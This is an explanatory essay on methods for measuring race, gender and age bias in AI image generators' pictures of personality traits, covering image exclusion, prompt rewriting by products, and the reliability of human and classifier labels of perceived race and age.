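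This finding is a reason for caution with trait prompts, but it doesn't show that "a portrait of a reliable person" would fail in the same way. The labels were technical terms in long prompts that also described a plot. Emotional scenes had lower alignment (0.45 to 0.51 on average) than neutral ones (0.58), and a plain portrait has no plot to interfere with the trait word. The unlabelled prompts also weren't free of personality cues, since Alice's described her as "a curious girl". The study didn't measure race, gender or age, and a generator could fail to show reliable behaviour but still draw more men for "reliable".

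When a trait prompt yields the same mix of people as the neutral prompt, the generator may not link the trait with any particular group, or the adjective may have had no effect on the images. To find out which, researchers could shuffle 50 images from each prompt and ask a rater which prompt produced each one. A rater who is guessing will get about 50 of the 100 right, and will get 59 or more right less than 5% of the time.

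If the mix of people clearly differs from the neutral prompt's, the adjective has evidently changed the pictures, and this check adds little. A rater could pass it by stereotype alone, matching every older man with "reliable". The neutral prompt is needed in both cases, because without it a skew that appears for every prompt looks like an effect of the trait.

Automatic scores of how well a picture matches its prompt are a poor substitute for this check. In FLUX, visible cues improved personality alignment, but the score from CLIP, a model that compares images with text, fell from 0.256 to 0.187. Tong and colleagues think the score probably fell because the prompts were longer.

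Replacing the adjective with visible cues would not solve the problem for a demographic test either. The researchers' list of cues for low agreeableness includes "stiff formal or militaristic styling", and a generator may associate such clothes with men. The test would then measure the generator's associations with those clothes instead of with low agreeableness.

### Which images count

Some prompts that ask for a person produce images with nobody in them, and Naik and Nushi dropped Stable Diffusion from their trait analysis for this reason. In Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation*, a test of DALL-E, the prompt "rich people" sometimes produced only scenery.

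In other images, viewers can't tell the person's race or age. Naik and Nushi excluded "a tax collector" from their occupation prompts because the results were consistently caricatures without a clear race or age. (They nevertheless report tax collectors among the occupations with many people over 60.) They also excluded prompts whose images consistently hid the face behind equipment, such as a photographer's camera.

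They write that they also excluded individual images labeled "unclear", but their charts of race by trait still include an "unclear" share, so it is uncertain how many images each percentage is based on.

Fraser and colleagues excluded an image if even one of the three annotators saw no cue to the attribute, for example because the person had purple skin or an object in front of their face. For age, this excluded 11% of Stable Diffusion's images, 8% of Midjourney's and 4% of DALL-E 2's. When DALL-E 2 produced a drawing or a black-and-white picture, the researchers in effect discarded it by rerunning the prompt until they got a colour photograph.

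Discarding images can create or hide an association unless it removes every group at the same rate. Suppose a neutral prompt and two trait prompts produce 100 images each, some of the men appear as cartoons, and the researcher discards all cartoons.

| Prompt | Men | Women | Male cartoons discarded | Share of women before | Share of women after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a person" | 60 | 40 | 0 | 40% | 40% |
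| "a gullible person" | 60 | 40 | 30 | 40% | 57% |
| "a boastful person" | 80 | 20 | 50 | 20% | 40% |

"Gullible" had no effect on gender, but now appears to favour women. "Boastful" halved the share of women, but now looks exactly like the neutral prompt. The general rule is simplest in terms of odds:

odds of a woman after discarding = odds before × (share of women's images kept / share of men's images kept)

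For "gullible", the odds of an image showing a woman rather than a man are 40 to 60 before any images are discarded. The researcher keeps all the images of women and half of those of men. This doubles the odds to 40 to 30, so women appear in 57% of the remaining images.

Researchers can also calculate bounds on the possible error without knowing what the unlabelled images show. If a share d of the images has no label, and a share s of the labelled images shows young people, the share showing young people if every face were clear would be between s(1 − d) and s(1 − d) + d. With 11% unlabelled and 60% of the rest young, the range is 53% to 64%. With half the images unlabelled, it would be 30% to 80%, which is too wide to detect most associations.

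Pictures of scenery are different because they contain no person whose age or race could be missing from the data. Excluding them limits the measurement to who appears in images that contain people. That is reasonable, but the result could mislead if, for example, a generator illustrates "a detached person" with an empty landscape in cases where it would otherwise have drawn an older man.

Naik and Nushi kept the first 50 images with people for each adjective. This gives every adjective the same sample size but hides how many images had to be generated to reach 50. Results for an adjective that needed 55 images are much safer to interpret than results for one that needed 150. Publishing the number of discarded images for each prompt, with the reasons, would let readers see this difference.

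### When the product changes the prompt

Many products alter a researcher's prompt before it reaches the image network. An early example is DALL-E 2, which OpenAI changed in July 2022 to diversify its images of people. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* reported that after the change, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. It did not explain the technique, but according to an article in the AI Incident Database, a spokesperson told *New Scientist* that OpenAI modified the prompts.

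Fraser and colleagues generated their images that October, so their DALL-E 2 results describe the altered product. An alteration of this kind can make a trait look weaker than it is in the underlying model. Suppose that the product adds a gender to a share r of all prompts, chosen without regard to the adjective, and that the image network always obeys. The difference between a trait prompt and the neutral prompt then shrinks:

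observed difference = (1 − r) × difference in the underlying model

For example, if the model alone would produce 90% men for "a rational person" and 70% for "a person", and the product inserts "man" or "woman" with equal probability into half of the prompts, users would get 70% and 60%, so the difference would shrink from 20 points to 10. If the product modified prompts with some adjectives more often than others, it could create differences between adjectives that the model alone wouldn't produce.

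With DALL-E 3, rewriting became a standard step. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explains that ChatGPT rewrote users' requests before passing them to the image generator, partly to add detail and partly to give people "specific attributes". Images from an early version had mostly shown people who were white, young and female, so OpenAI adjusted ChatGPT's instructions to describe a wider range of people. Early versions sometimes overcorrected, adding people to scenes that had none.

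OpenAI also tested having a second language model revise the prompt again. On its own measure of the desired behaviour, the adjusted instructions scored 64.0 alone and up to 77.1 with this extra step. The company launched DALL-E 3 without the extra step because of speed, performance and user experience. It also warned that ChatGPT and the API, the interface for programmers, could give different results because their safeguards differed. Readers of a study that names only "DALL-E 3" therefore cannot tell which version of the prompt the generator received.

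The instructions can change without a new model. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) recounts how Derek Leben extracted ChatGPT's image instructions in December 2023, which told the model to specify people's gender and ancestry and to assign different ancestries with "EQUAL probability". Leben and Vincent Conitzer reported that this rule had disappeared a month later. While ChatGPT followed the rule, images for "an ambitious person" and "a lazy person" would have shown a similar mix of races whatever the image network had learned, but the same test in January could have had a different result.

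Google's attempt at diversity drew more attention. In February 2024, it paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people. Popular AI reports that Google said it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but hadn't accounted for contexts where that was inappropriate.

In March 2025, OpenAI moved image generation into the language model itself (*Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card*, 2025). A later version can also search the web and reason about a request before drawing, which *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes as turning "a basic prompt into a well-researched and thought-through final image". The prompt "A portrait of a reliable person" specifies very little, so much of the image depends on this process.

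Neither that document nor OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, which covers the successor, reports an evaluation of race, gender or age, though OpenAI did describe one for DALL-E 3. Both focus on preventing harmful images. In version 2.5, a language model checks requests against OpenAI's policies before any image is generated, and the product refuses those that fail. If an adjective such as "threatening" led to refusals, a trait test would be missing the images for those prompts too.

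Researchers can see some of the rewriting. OpenAI's *Image generation* guide describes two options for programmers, the Image API for making a single image from one prompt and the Responses API for making images within a conversation. With the Responses API, a language model such as GPT-5.5 automatically revises the prompt, and according to the *Image generation* tool page, the new text appears in a field called "revised_prompt". Saving that text helps researchers locate the source of an association. If the revised prompts mention a woman in 70 of 100 cases for "a caring person" but in 40 of 100 for "a person", the language model has introduced a difference before any image is generated.

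Downloadable models may contain a similar step. Park and colleagues decoded the text embeddings of neutral occupation prompts back into words and found gendered terms absent from the prompts. These terms became much rarer when the researchers removed the model's standing instructions. The demographic attributes in the decoded text matched those in the images 64% of the time, but that figure is hard to judge without knowing the rate expected by chance, which would be high if both the text and the images mostly depicted men.

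A downloaded model stays the same until its owner replaces it, so other researchers can repeat a test years later if they use the exact version. Wu and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in October 2022, produced people of only one gender for two of ten occupations, while Stable Diffusion XL, released nine months later, did so for eight. For an online product, the name and version may not be enough, because the company can change the instructions overnight. Researchers should therefore also report the date and access route, and generate the trait and neutral images through the same route at about the same time.

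## Labelling perceived race in generated faces

A generated face does not show a real person, so researchers cannot settle a disagreement about its race by asking the person. Labels of perceived race are still useful because viewers encounter a generator's stereotypes through how the faces look to them. But researchers have to decide which racial categories to offer, whose perceptions to count and how to combine differing answers. Each decision can change how many images are counted in a group such as "white man over 60".

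### Race categories and skin tone

The main argument for using race categories is that people hold stereotypes about groups such as East Asian or Middle Eastern people, rather than about everyone with a certain shade of skin. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2021), who present a dataset of 108,501 labelled photographs in *FairFace*, give three reasons for labelling race instead of skin colour. Lighting changes how skin colour appears in a photograph. Skin colour also varies widely within each group, and even in one person over time. It is also a single dimension, while people perceive race from many features at once. In their photographs, skin colour could not separate East Asian from white faces.

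Fraser and colleagues chose skin colour, which they call the "more objective measure". Calling a face "darker" implies nothing about ancestry or culture, whereas race categories depend on social conventions. FairFace's race categories are adapted from the groups in the US census. They count Latino as a race, though many people regard it as an ethnicity, and split Asian people into several groups. There is no category for Native Americans or Pacific Islanders because the researchers found too few photographs of them.

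| Scheme | Values | Main drawback for a trait test |
|---|---|---|
| Seven races | White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern, Latino | Viewers often disagree about similar-looking groups |
| Six races | The same, with East and Southeast Asian merged | Hides differences between the two merged groups |
| Four races | White, Black, Asian, Indian | No category for Latino or Middle Eastern people |
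| Three-level skin colour | Lighter, in between, darker | Cannot separate groups with similar skin |
| Fitzpatrick scale | Six skin types | Represents darker skin poorly |
| Monk scale | Ten tones | Lighting can shift a face by more than one tone |

The Fitzpatrick scale comes from dermatology, where it described how skin reacts to the sun, mainly in white people. The sociologist Ellis Monk's scale covers a wider range of skin tones and avoids racial categories.

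Merging racial categories makes labelling easier. In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) trained a race classifier on FairFace. It correctly labelled 73% of photographs with seven races and 78% with six. With two genders and four age bands, using six races instead of seven also reduces the number of combinations of race, gender and age from 56 to 48. But researchers using those six races could not identify an adjective that produces Southeast Asian people in particular, and researchers measuring only skin colour could not have found the link that Naik and Nushi reported between "vigorous" and East Asian people.

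### Measuring skin tone from pixels

Software can measure skin tone without asking anyone to judge it. Balestri used this procedure on the images from OpenAI's and Google's generators:

1. Even out the contrast between light and dark areas, then blend the result with the original picture.
2. Correct the colours on the assumption that the brightest part of the background is white.
3. Locate the face and select its skin, leaving out the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and lips.
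4. Sort the skin pixels into four clusters of similar colour and average the largest clusters, using enough of them to cover at least 36% of the skin.
5. Find the closest colour on the Monk scale, the Fitzpatrick scale and a third scale called PERLA.

The race classifier labelled nearly everyone from both generators white, so an audit that recorded only race would have missed the difference in skin tone between them. For the prompt "a person", the average Monk tone was 3.5 in OpenAI's images and 5.1 in Google's, on a scale where 10 is the darkest. The two lightest Fitzpatrick types made up 94% of OpenAI's images and 28% of Google's.

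Make-up may explain part of this result. Google's generator drew almost only women for this prompt, and Balestri noticed that the women in both generators' images often wore blush or warm-toned make-up, which the software measures as darker skin. The colour correction also has a weakness, because the brightest part of a generated background might be a yellow lamp or a sunset.

Such corrections aim to separate the skin's own colour from the light falling on it. An instrument could have measured that colour on a photographed person, but a generated face has no real skin, so the software can at best estimate what colour viewers would think the skin is. In generated faces, skin tone therefore lacks a ground truth, as race does, although its measurement is easier to repeat.

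### How people label a face

Naik and Nushi hired crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paid them an average of $12 an hour. They accepted only workers with the site's "Master's" qualification and excluded those who had done poor work in a pilot. Three workers labelled each image. Each worker first indicated whether the image showed a cartoon, a human or no human, and then gave the gender, race and age of the people in it. The researchers used the majority vote for each image.

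To explain the task, the researchers showed the workers 37 labelled example faces from FairFace. Examples make workers more consistent because they show roughly where the categories divide. But workers also learn FairFace's boundaries, which may differ from the ones they would have drawn themselves. The 37 faces could not cover all 56 combinations of race, gender and age, so workers had to judge some without an example.

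Fraser and colleagues labelled the faces themselves, aiming to record what an average viewer would probably perceive. This is slightly different from reporting their own perceptions, because they had to predict other people's.

### Majority votes, averages and the full spread

Suppose that each viewer has a probability p of seeing a certain face as Latino, and that three viewers answer independently. The probability that at least two of them answer "Latino" is

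3p² − 2p³

If 20% of viewers see each face in an ambiguous set as Latino and 80% see it as white, a majority vote of three viewers will label only about 10% of the faces Latino. The labels therefore make the set look more uniformly white than it looks to viewers, which exaggerates racial concentration.

The same formula shows why majority votes are popular. If every viewer would call a face Black on reflection, but each worker clicks the wrong answer 10% of the time, the majority will be wrong in less than 3% of cases. Majority voting works well when disagreement comes from carelessness, but badly when people see the same face differently. Researchers can tell carelessness from differences in perception by showing workers some of the same images again later, because most careless errors will disappear the second time while most differences in perception will remain.

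Keeping the full spread of answers avoids the exaggeration. A face that two workers call white and one calls Latino adds two thirds to the white count and one third to the Latino count. Over many images, the Latino share in the first example stays at 20%. The drawback is that every careless answer also stays in the data.

Averaging, which Fraser and colleagues used, also gives each labeller equal weight, but it needs ordered categories, such as "lighter", "in between" and "darker". Racial categories such as Black and East Asian have no order, so they can't be averaged. An average can also hide disagreement. A score of 0 could mean that all three labellers chose "in between", or that each chose a different label.

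Majority voting has another problem when a study counts combinations. Imagine three workers who disagree about one face:

| | Race | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | White | Man | 18–40 |
| Worker 2 | White | Woman | 40–60 |
| Worker 3 | Latino | Man | 40–60 |
| Majority | White | Man | 40–60 |

The image counts as a white man between 40 and 60, though no worker chose that combination. This can happen only if the workers disagree about all three attributes, so it should be rare, but keeping each worker's full answer would prevent it.

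If one worker called a face white, another Latino and the third Middle Eastern, Naik and Nushi would have labelled it "unclear" because no label had a majority. If Latino and Middle Eastern faces end up without a majority label more often than Black faces, excluding unclear images lowers the measured share of Latino and Middle Eastern faces.

### How much labellers agree

The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

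kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. For skin colour, Fraser and colleagues reported kappas of 0.57 for Midjourney's images, 0.64 for DALL-E 2's and 0.54 for Stable Diffusion's. For gender, they were between 0.75 and 0.92.

They say agreement was lower partly because skin colour varied continuously, so many faces fell near the boundary between two levels, whereas most faces looked clearly male or female. The lighting also varied from image to image, and Stable Diffusion's pictures looked less realistic than the others.

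The mix of people in the images may also have affected kappa. Suppose two labellers choose between "lighter" and "darker" and agree on 90% of images. If each calls half of the people lighter, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.80. If each calls 90% of them lighter, chance agreement is 82% and kappa falls to 0.44. DALL-E 2 had the most even mix of skin colours of the three generators, which would tend to raise its kappa.

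Annotators don't necessarily agree less on race than on skin colour. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), two people labelled 648 pictures from a large web dataset used to train image generators. They chose from seven racial groups and an "unclear" option, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.654. This weakens the claim that skin colour is the more objective choice, though it doesn't prove that race is easier to label, because the two studies used different images.

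The two labellers often disagreed about whether a person was white, Latino or Middle Eastern, and whether a person was East Asian or Southeast Asian. They also disagreed about whether people were Black or Latino, and whether they were Middle Eastern or South Asian. Latino was therefore hard to separate from three other categories. If an adjective appears to produce more white people and fewer Latino people, that result needs more careful checking than one showing more Black people and fewer East Asian people.

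A high kappa also doesn't show that other viewers would agree, because people with similar experience can agree about a face that viewers elsewhere would place in a different group. The three labellers in the study by Fraser and colleagues were women in their 30s and 40s with lighter to medium skin. They had grown up in different parts of the world but had all studied at Western universities. The researchers acknowledge that these backgrounds may have influenced the labels.

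This matters most for faces that look multiracial, since no scheme in the table of categories has a multiracial option. A viewer who sees both Black and white ancestry in a face has to pick one, and viewers from different countries may well pick differently. To measure these differences, researchers would need to show the same faces to labellers from several countries and racial groups and report each group's answers separately. Naik and Nushi reported only the combined result from three workers per image, and Fraser and colleagues had only three labellers in total, so neither study can show how much the choice of labellers mattered.

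### FairFace and classifiers trained on it

Classifiers can label thousands of images cheaply, but they reproduce the conventions of the human labels they are trained on. Many race classifiers are trained on FairFace, a dataset drawn mainly from a public collection of Flickr photographs. To build it, Kärkkäinen and Joo first had workers label 7,125 random faces and used those labels to estimate the racial mix of each country's photographs. To keep white people from dominating the dataset, they then adjusted how many photographs they took from each country, and eventually stopped using photographs from the United States and Europe.

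Three workers labelled each face. If all three disagreed, three more labelled it, and the researchers discarded the face if the second group could not agree either. The researchers then trained a model on these labels, ran it on the same photographs and rechecked by hand every label that differed from the model's prediction.

Both steps make a classifier's test results better than they would be on all faces. The dataset leaves out the most ambiguous faces, and nobody rechecked the faces that the workers and the model mislabelled in the same way.

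The dataset's balance did not make race labels equally accurate for every group. In a comparison that used four races, FairFace's classifier agreed with FairFace's labels for 93.7% of white faces but only 75.4% of non-white faces. These figures don't measure how often the classifier matched the way the people in the photographs describe themselves.

AlDahoul and colleagues tested several classifiers on FairFace's seven race categories. Their own was the most accurate at 73%, followed by FairFace's at 72%, and CLIP reached 64% without extra training. The small gap between the top two suggests that better software alone may not help much, because some of the errors come from faces that people also find ambiguous. When they used six categories, their classifier found Asian faces the easiest to label, followed by Black faces, and Latino and Middle Eastern faces the hardest.

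### Checking a classifier with prompts that name a race

A classifier trained on photographs may behave differently on generated faces. To test this, AlDahoul and colleagues used Stable Diffusion XL to generate 10,000 images for each of six races, with prompts such as "a photo of a Black person". They treated the race in the prompt as the correct label. By this measure, their classifier was 88% accurate, compared with 78% on photographs.

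The test is circular because it measures the classifier and the generator together. If the prompt specifies a Latino person and the classifier labels the face "Middle Eastern", the classifier may have misread the face, or the generator may have produced a face that most viewers would also call Middle Eastern. Only Latino faces were harder to classify in the generated images than in photographs. AlDahoul and colleagues suggest that the generator's training data may include many pictures labelled Latino that show people who look Indian or Middle Eastern, which would mean that the errors come at least partly from the generator.

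Researchers have interpreted the same kind of mismatch in opposite ways. In another experiment, AlDahoul and colleagues count mismatches as the generator's errors. For a modified version of Stable Diffusion XL, the classifier's label matched the requested race in 87% of images of a person with the Eiffel Tower in the background, but in 60% of images of a person with green hair and glasses. The generator may have ignored the requested race more often in the second prompt, or the glasses may have made the classifier less accurate. FairFace's classifier found white people in at least 9% of DALL-E 2's images for "black mail carrier", and Naik and Nushi also attribute this mismatch to the generator.

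A high match rate can be misleading too, if the generator draws everyone of a given race alike. AlDahoul and colleagues call this racial homogenization. In a sample of Stable Diffusion XL's pictures of Middle Eastern people, all of the men had beards and brown skin, and the women appeared to be wearing traditional clothes. A classifier can easily label such pictures. But if the prompt "a reliable person" produces a clean-shaven Middle Eastern man in a suit, the classifier may be much more likely to mislabel him, and the 88% doesn't measure its accuracy on pictures like that.

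To measure homogenization, the researchers generated 1,000 images for each race and turned each face into an embedding. They compared every face with all others of the same race using cosine similarity, which Tong and colleagues also used to compare personality profiles. Middle Eastern faces were the most alike, with an average similarity of 0.61, and white faces were the least alike.

Part of this difference could come from the embedding. Kärkkäinen and Joo point out that a network trained mostly on white faces becomes good at telling white faces apart, so they look more varied by this kind of measure. But the embedding can't explain all of the homogenization. After AlDahoul and colleagues trained the generator further on varied photographs, the average for Middle Eastern faces fell to 0.41 with the same embedding, so the network could detect variety in these faces when it was there.

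The labelling problem is clearer in SDXL-Inc, the modified generator with the Eiffel Tower prompt. It has 12 sets of weights, one for each combination of six races and two genders, and uses a randomly chosen set for each image. Each race should therefore make up about 16.7% of the people in every occupation, but in the classifier's labels the shares of Latino and Middle Eastern people often differed from this.

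| Occupation | Latino | Middle Eastern | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 5.8% | 27.9% | 33.7% |
| Doctor | 5.7% | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| Soldier | 16.8% | 16.2% | 33.0% |
| Sushi chef | 21.6% | 11.3% | 32.9% |

The two groups together stay close to the expected third, but the split between them varies by occupation. For accountants, the classifier can have labelled at most 35% of the images made with the Latino weights as "Latino". Either the generator drew Latino accountants with features that people associate with the Middle East, or the classifier reacted to something else the accountants had in common, such as glasses or beards.

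An adjective could have the same effect. If "intelligent" changed the look of Latino faces in this way, a study would report more Middle Eastern people for that adjective even if the generator produced each race in the same proportion as for the neutral prompt. A correction based on one overall error rate would not remove this difference. Merging the Latino and Middle Eastern categories would remove it, but would also hide any real stereotype about Middle Eastern people.

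A study could avoid this circularity by having people label a random sample of its own trait images without seeing the prompts, then comparing their labels with the classifier's labels for the same images. Any disagreement would be about how the faces look, regardless of whether the generator followed the prompt.

### Why correlation across prompts is not accuracy

Naik and Nushi had DALL-E 2's trait images labelled by both human workers and FairFace's classifier. For each adjective, they calculated the shares of white and Black people according to each set of labels. Across the adjectives, the correlation between the human and classifier shares was 0.93 for white people and 0.98 for Black people. They could not calculate meaningful correlations for the other five races, because these appeared too rarely. The link between East Asian people and "vigorous" therefore comes only from the human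 labels, and there is no evidence that the classifier would have found it.

Correlations this high suggest that the classifier ranks adjectives in much the same order as people do, but they don't show that its shares are right. Here is an invented example:

| Adjective | White, according to people | White, according to the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 30% |
| B | 70% | 50% |
| C | 90% | 70% |

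The correlation is 1, but the classifier underestimates the share of white people by 20 percentage points for every adjective. This would have little effect on comparisons between adjectives, but it would make the faces generated for each adjective look less racially concentrated than they are.

Even identical shares don't show that the labels for individual images agree. Suppose that people and the classifier each label 30 of 50 images white. The two sets of 30 may be identical, or they may share as few as 10 images, in which case the labels disagree on the other 40. Such disagreements can distort counts for combinations of attributes. If the classifier labels the wrong people white, its totals for white people and for older people can both be right while its total for older white people is wrong.

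The workers and the classifier were not fully independent either. The classifier had learned from FairFace's labels, and the workers had studied 37 FairFace faces. Both may therefore have followed FairFace's conventions, and workers who had not seen those faces might have agreed with the classifier less.

### Vision-language models as labellers

A vision-language model gives written answers to questions about a picture, so researchers can use it to label race without training a classifier. Girrbach and colleagues used three of these models to create training data for a race classifier. They searched for web pictures whose captions contained words related to each of seven racial groups, such as country names, and had the models label a million pictures per group. They kept only pictures that all three models labelled the same way, using 25,000 per group and another 25,000 that all three labelled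 unclear.

The resulting classifier gave the expected label for 87.4% of the test pictures. With eight equally common labels, that corresponds to a kappa of about 0.86. But the test pictures had passed the same filter, so they were already easy for three models to label. On the 648 pictures that people labelled, the classifier's average kappa with a human labeller was 0.638.

That figure is more encouraging than it looks, because the two people agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.654, so replacing one of them with the classifier would have made little difference to the level of agreement on these pictures. People may agree less on other images. Girrbach and colleagues attribute the 0.654 partly to having used the classifier's own labels to select the pictures, and note that other studies found less agreement between people.

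They also tried accepting only the classifier's most confident labels, and the share of white people rose. This is direct evidence that pictures with uncertain labels are not a random sample. A trait study that discarded them would probably overstate the share of white people in a generator's pictures.

Other models do much worse. In *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026) tested six models that write answers by gradually filling in masked text rather than adding one word at a time. On FairFace, accuracy fell to nearly zero for some racial groups. An audit using such a labeller would find almost nobody from these groups under any adjective, so it would report that the faces were concentrated in other groups, though viewers would not see this. These are small open models, so the result does not show how the strongest current systems would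 perform.

The form of the question can also bias the answer. When Atabuzzaman and Thomas compared models on yes-or-no questions about objects in pictures, two older models answered "yes" more than 95% of the time, while most of the newer diffusion models leaned towards "no". If a researcher asked "Is this person white?", such a bias could raise or lower the measured share of white faces for every prompt.

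On multiple-choice questions, the diffusion models often failed when the right answer was shorter than the wrong ones. The experiment did not use race labels, but the same bias could affect a list of races, because "White" and "Black" are much shorter than "Southeast Asian" and "Middle Eastern". Researchers can check for it by replacing the race names with codes of equal length and seeing whether the labels change.

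FairFace is also the usual benchmark for vision language models. *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024), for example, used it to evaluate FaceScanPaliGemma. A high score on FairFace means that a model reproduces the labels one group of workers gave to photographs of real people. For generated faces, agreement with several people who labelled a sample of the same images is better evidence, especially if the study also reports how well those people agree with one another.

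## Labelling perceived age in generated faces

Age should be easier to label than race, because it is a number and researchers can check a guess about a real person's age against their date of birth. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests age-estimation software this way, using collections that include more than six million visa photographs with recorded ages.

A generated face has only an apparent age, which is roughly the average of what many viewers would guess. The age in the prompt can't serve as the true value, because the generator may draw a face that looks older or younger. In one example from *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026), a prompt for an 11-year-old girl produced a face that looked 14 to 16.

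### Bands, levels and years

Most studies sort faces into age bands, but they draw the boundaries in different places, so the same face can get different labels. Naik and Nushi used under 18, 18–40, 40–60 and over 60. Wei and colleagues called everyone under 40 young and everyone from 60 up old. *FairImagen* (2025) has three adult bands with boundaries at about 30 and 55.

| Apparent age | Naik and Nushi | Wei and colleagues | *FairImagen* |
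|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 18–40 | Young | Young |
| 35 | 18–40 | Young | Middle-aged |
| 45 | 40–60 | Middle-aged | Middle-aged |
| 58 | 40–60 | Middle-aged | Elderly |

*FairImagen* explains that it uses age bands because it is hard to tell 35 from 38 in a generated image. Bands make that distinction unnecessary for most faces, but not for those near a boundary. If a labeller guesses five years too high, a face that looks 38 to most viewers is labelled 43 and moves from the 18–40 band to the 40–60 band, while a face that looks 29 is labelled 34 and stays in the same band.

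How often this happens depends on the size of the errors. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of five years, the average error is about four years. A face that looks 38 is then labelled as over 40 about 34% of the time, and a face that looks 29 only about 1% of the time.

Wide bands also distort comparisons between adjectives. If every "lazy" face looked 20 and every "ambitious" face looked 37, both prompts would have 100% of their faces in the 18–40 band. If every "rational" face looked 42, that prompt would have 0% in the band, even though 42 is much closer to 37 than 20 is.

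Wei and colleagues tested eight image generators with a neutral prompt. In six of them, more than 80% of the faces looked 20 to 39. In another, SANA, more than 60% looked like white girls and young women aged 10 to 19. This age difference disappeared when the researchers merged everyone under 40 into one "young" group to count combinations.

Wide age bands can hide differences that matter when testing race, gender and age together. If the women generated for an adjective looked 24 and the men 36, a table with an 18–40 band would show no link between gender and age. Such gaps seem likely, because Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan found that online media represent women as younger than men.

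Three-level scales, such as the "younger", "in between" and "older" labels that Fraser and colleagues used, are easier for labellers to use but have the same weakness. Estimates in years preserve the most information. Researchers can sort them into bands later and check whether a result holds when the boundary moves from 40 to 35 or 45. An 18–40 band would probably have hidden the three-year gap in mean apparent age that Balestri found between OpenAI's generator and Google's. However, a single estimate in years looks more precise than it is.

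### How people judge age

The three annotators in the study by Fraser and colleagues agreed on perceived age with a kappa of 0.76 for Midjourney's images, 0.68 for DALL-E 2's and 0.54 for Stable Diffusion's. They agreed less on age than on gender for all three generators. They agreed more on age than on skin colour for Midjourney, slightly more for DALL-E 2, and equally on both for Stable Diffusion.

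Kappa probably differs between generators partly because their mixes of ages differ. Midjourney produced people of a wide range of ages, while the other two generators produced mostly young people, and kappa tends to be lower when most faces fall into one age group.

Studies with photographs of real people suggest that individual viewers can differ widely. In *Your ID, please?*, 68 observers estimated the ages of women aged 18 to 21, with and without make-up and face masks. One observer guessed 2.3 years too low on average, and another guessed 15 years too high. Only eight were within a year of the true age on average, while 53 overestimated by more than a year. An age band of 18–40 would allow for even the largest of these average errors, since a 20-year-old woman judged to be 35 would still fall within it.

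*A new framework for facial age estimation in humans and AIs* measures accuracy separately from any general tendency to guess too high or too low. By this measure, people became less accurate as the age of the faces increased from about 20 to about 60, then more accurate for older faces. The researchers suspect that viewers rely on signs of age that accumulate over a lifetime. If generated faces follow the same pattern, a boundary at 60 falls where human labellers are least accurate.

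Accuracy also varies with the ethnicity of the face. In *Recognizing Age-Separated Face Images*, participants assigned photographs to age groups. Indian participants chose the right age group for 31% of Indian faces and 56% of Caucasian faces, and Caucasian participants did so for 25% and 58%. Both sets of participants did better on Caucasian faces, so familiarity with one's own ethnicity cannot explain the gap. The photographs may have differed in difficulty.

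The viewer's background can also shift age estimates. *Cross-cultural perception of female facial appearance* reports that viewers from every ethnic group in the study judged Chinese women youngest and French women oldest, about five years apart on average. But French viewers gave the lowest estimates overall and South African viewers the highest. A study using viewers from one country could therefore place more faces above 40 than a study of the same images using viewers from another.

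The viewer's own age seems to matter less than expected. *Biases in human perception of facial age are present and more exaggerated* cites a study in which middle-aged observers were no better than young ones at judging middle-aged faces. In another study, older participants were less accurate overall and had no advantage with older faces. It is therefore probably not a serious problem that Fraser's three annotators were all in their 30s and 40s.

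### Age estimators on real photographs

The average error of age-estimation software on NIST's visa photographs fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 in 2024. Biometric Update's *Age estimation leaders emerge in NIST evaluation* reports that the leading algorithm, made by Idemia, had an average error of about 2.8 years on application photographs and 2.7 on border-crossing photographs.

These averages hide differences between groups. NIST found that errors were almost always larger for female faces, and that an algorithm that did well on some groups could do poorly on others. NIST uses region of birth rather than race, so its results don't directly match the racial categories of a trait study. The gaps may be narrowing. According to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, a later update to the tests showed that a new Innovatrics algorithm brought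 the company's average error for East African men and women below 3.5 years.

Software also differs from people in how it estimates the age of older faces. *Biases in human perception of facial age are present and more exaggerated* found that AI estimators lost more accuracy on older faces than human observers did. In *A new framework for facial age estimation in humans and AIs*, the estimators did not improve after 60 as people did, and the researchers suspect that the training data contained too few older adults. This is a good reason for a trait study to have people, not just software, label the oldest faces.

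### Tests on generated faces

In *Can Text-to-Image Generative Models Accurately Depict Age?*, Novikov, Vranka and colleagues (2025) tested two age estimators on generated faces. They wrote 12,960 prompts for selfies, each specifying one of 30 ages from 10 to 78, one of 212 nationalities and a gender, and ran them through three generators. They compared each face's estimated age with the age in its prompt.

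| Generator | Average error with MiVOLO-D1 | Average error with JAM |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL Epic Realism | 2.99 years | 3.52 years |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 3.89 years | 3.58 years |
| FLUX.1-dev | 5.26 years | 4.68 years |

As with AlDahoul's test of race labels, these figures combine the generator's errors with the estimator's. The two programs in the table still give different errors for the same FLUX images, so the choice of estimator affects the measured error.

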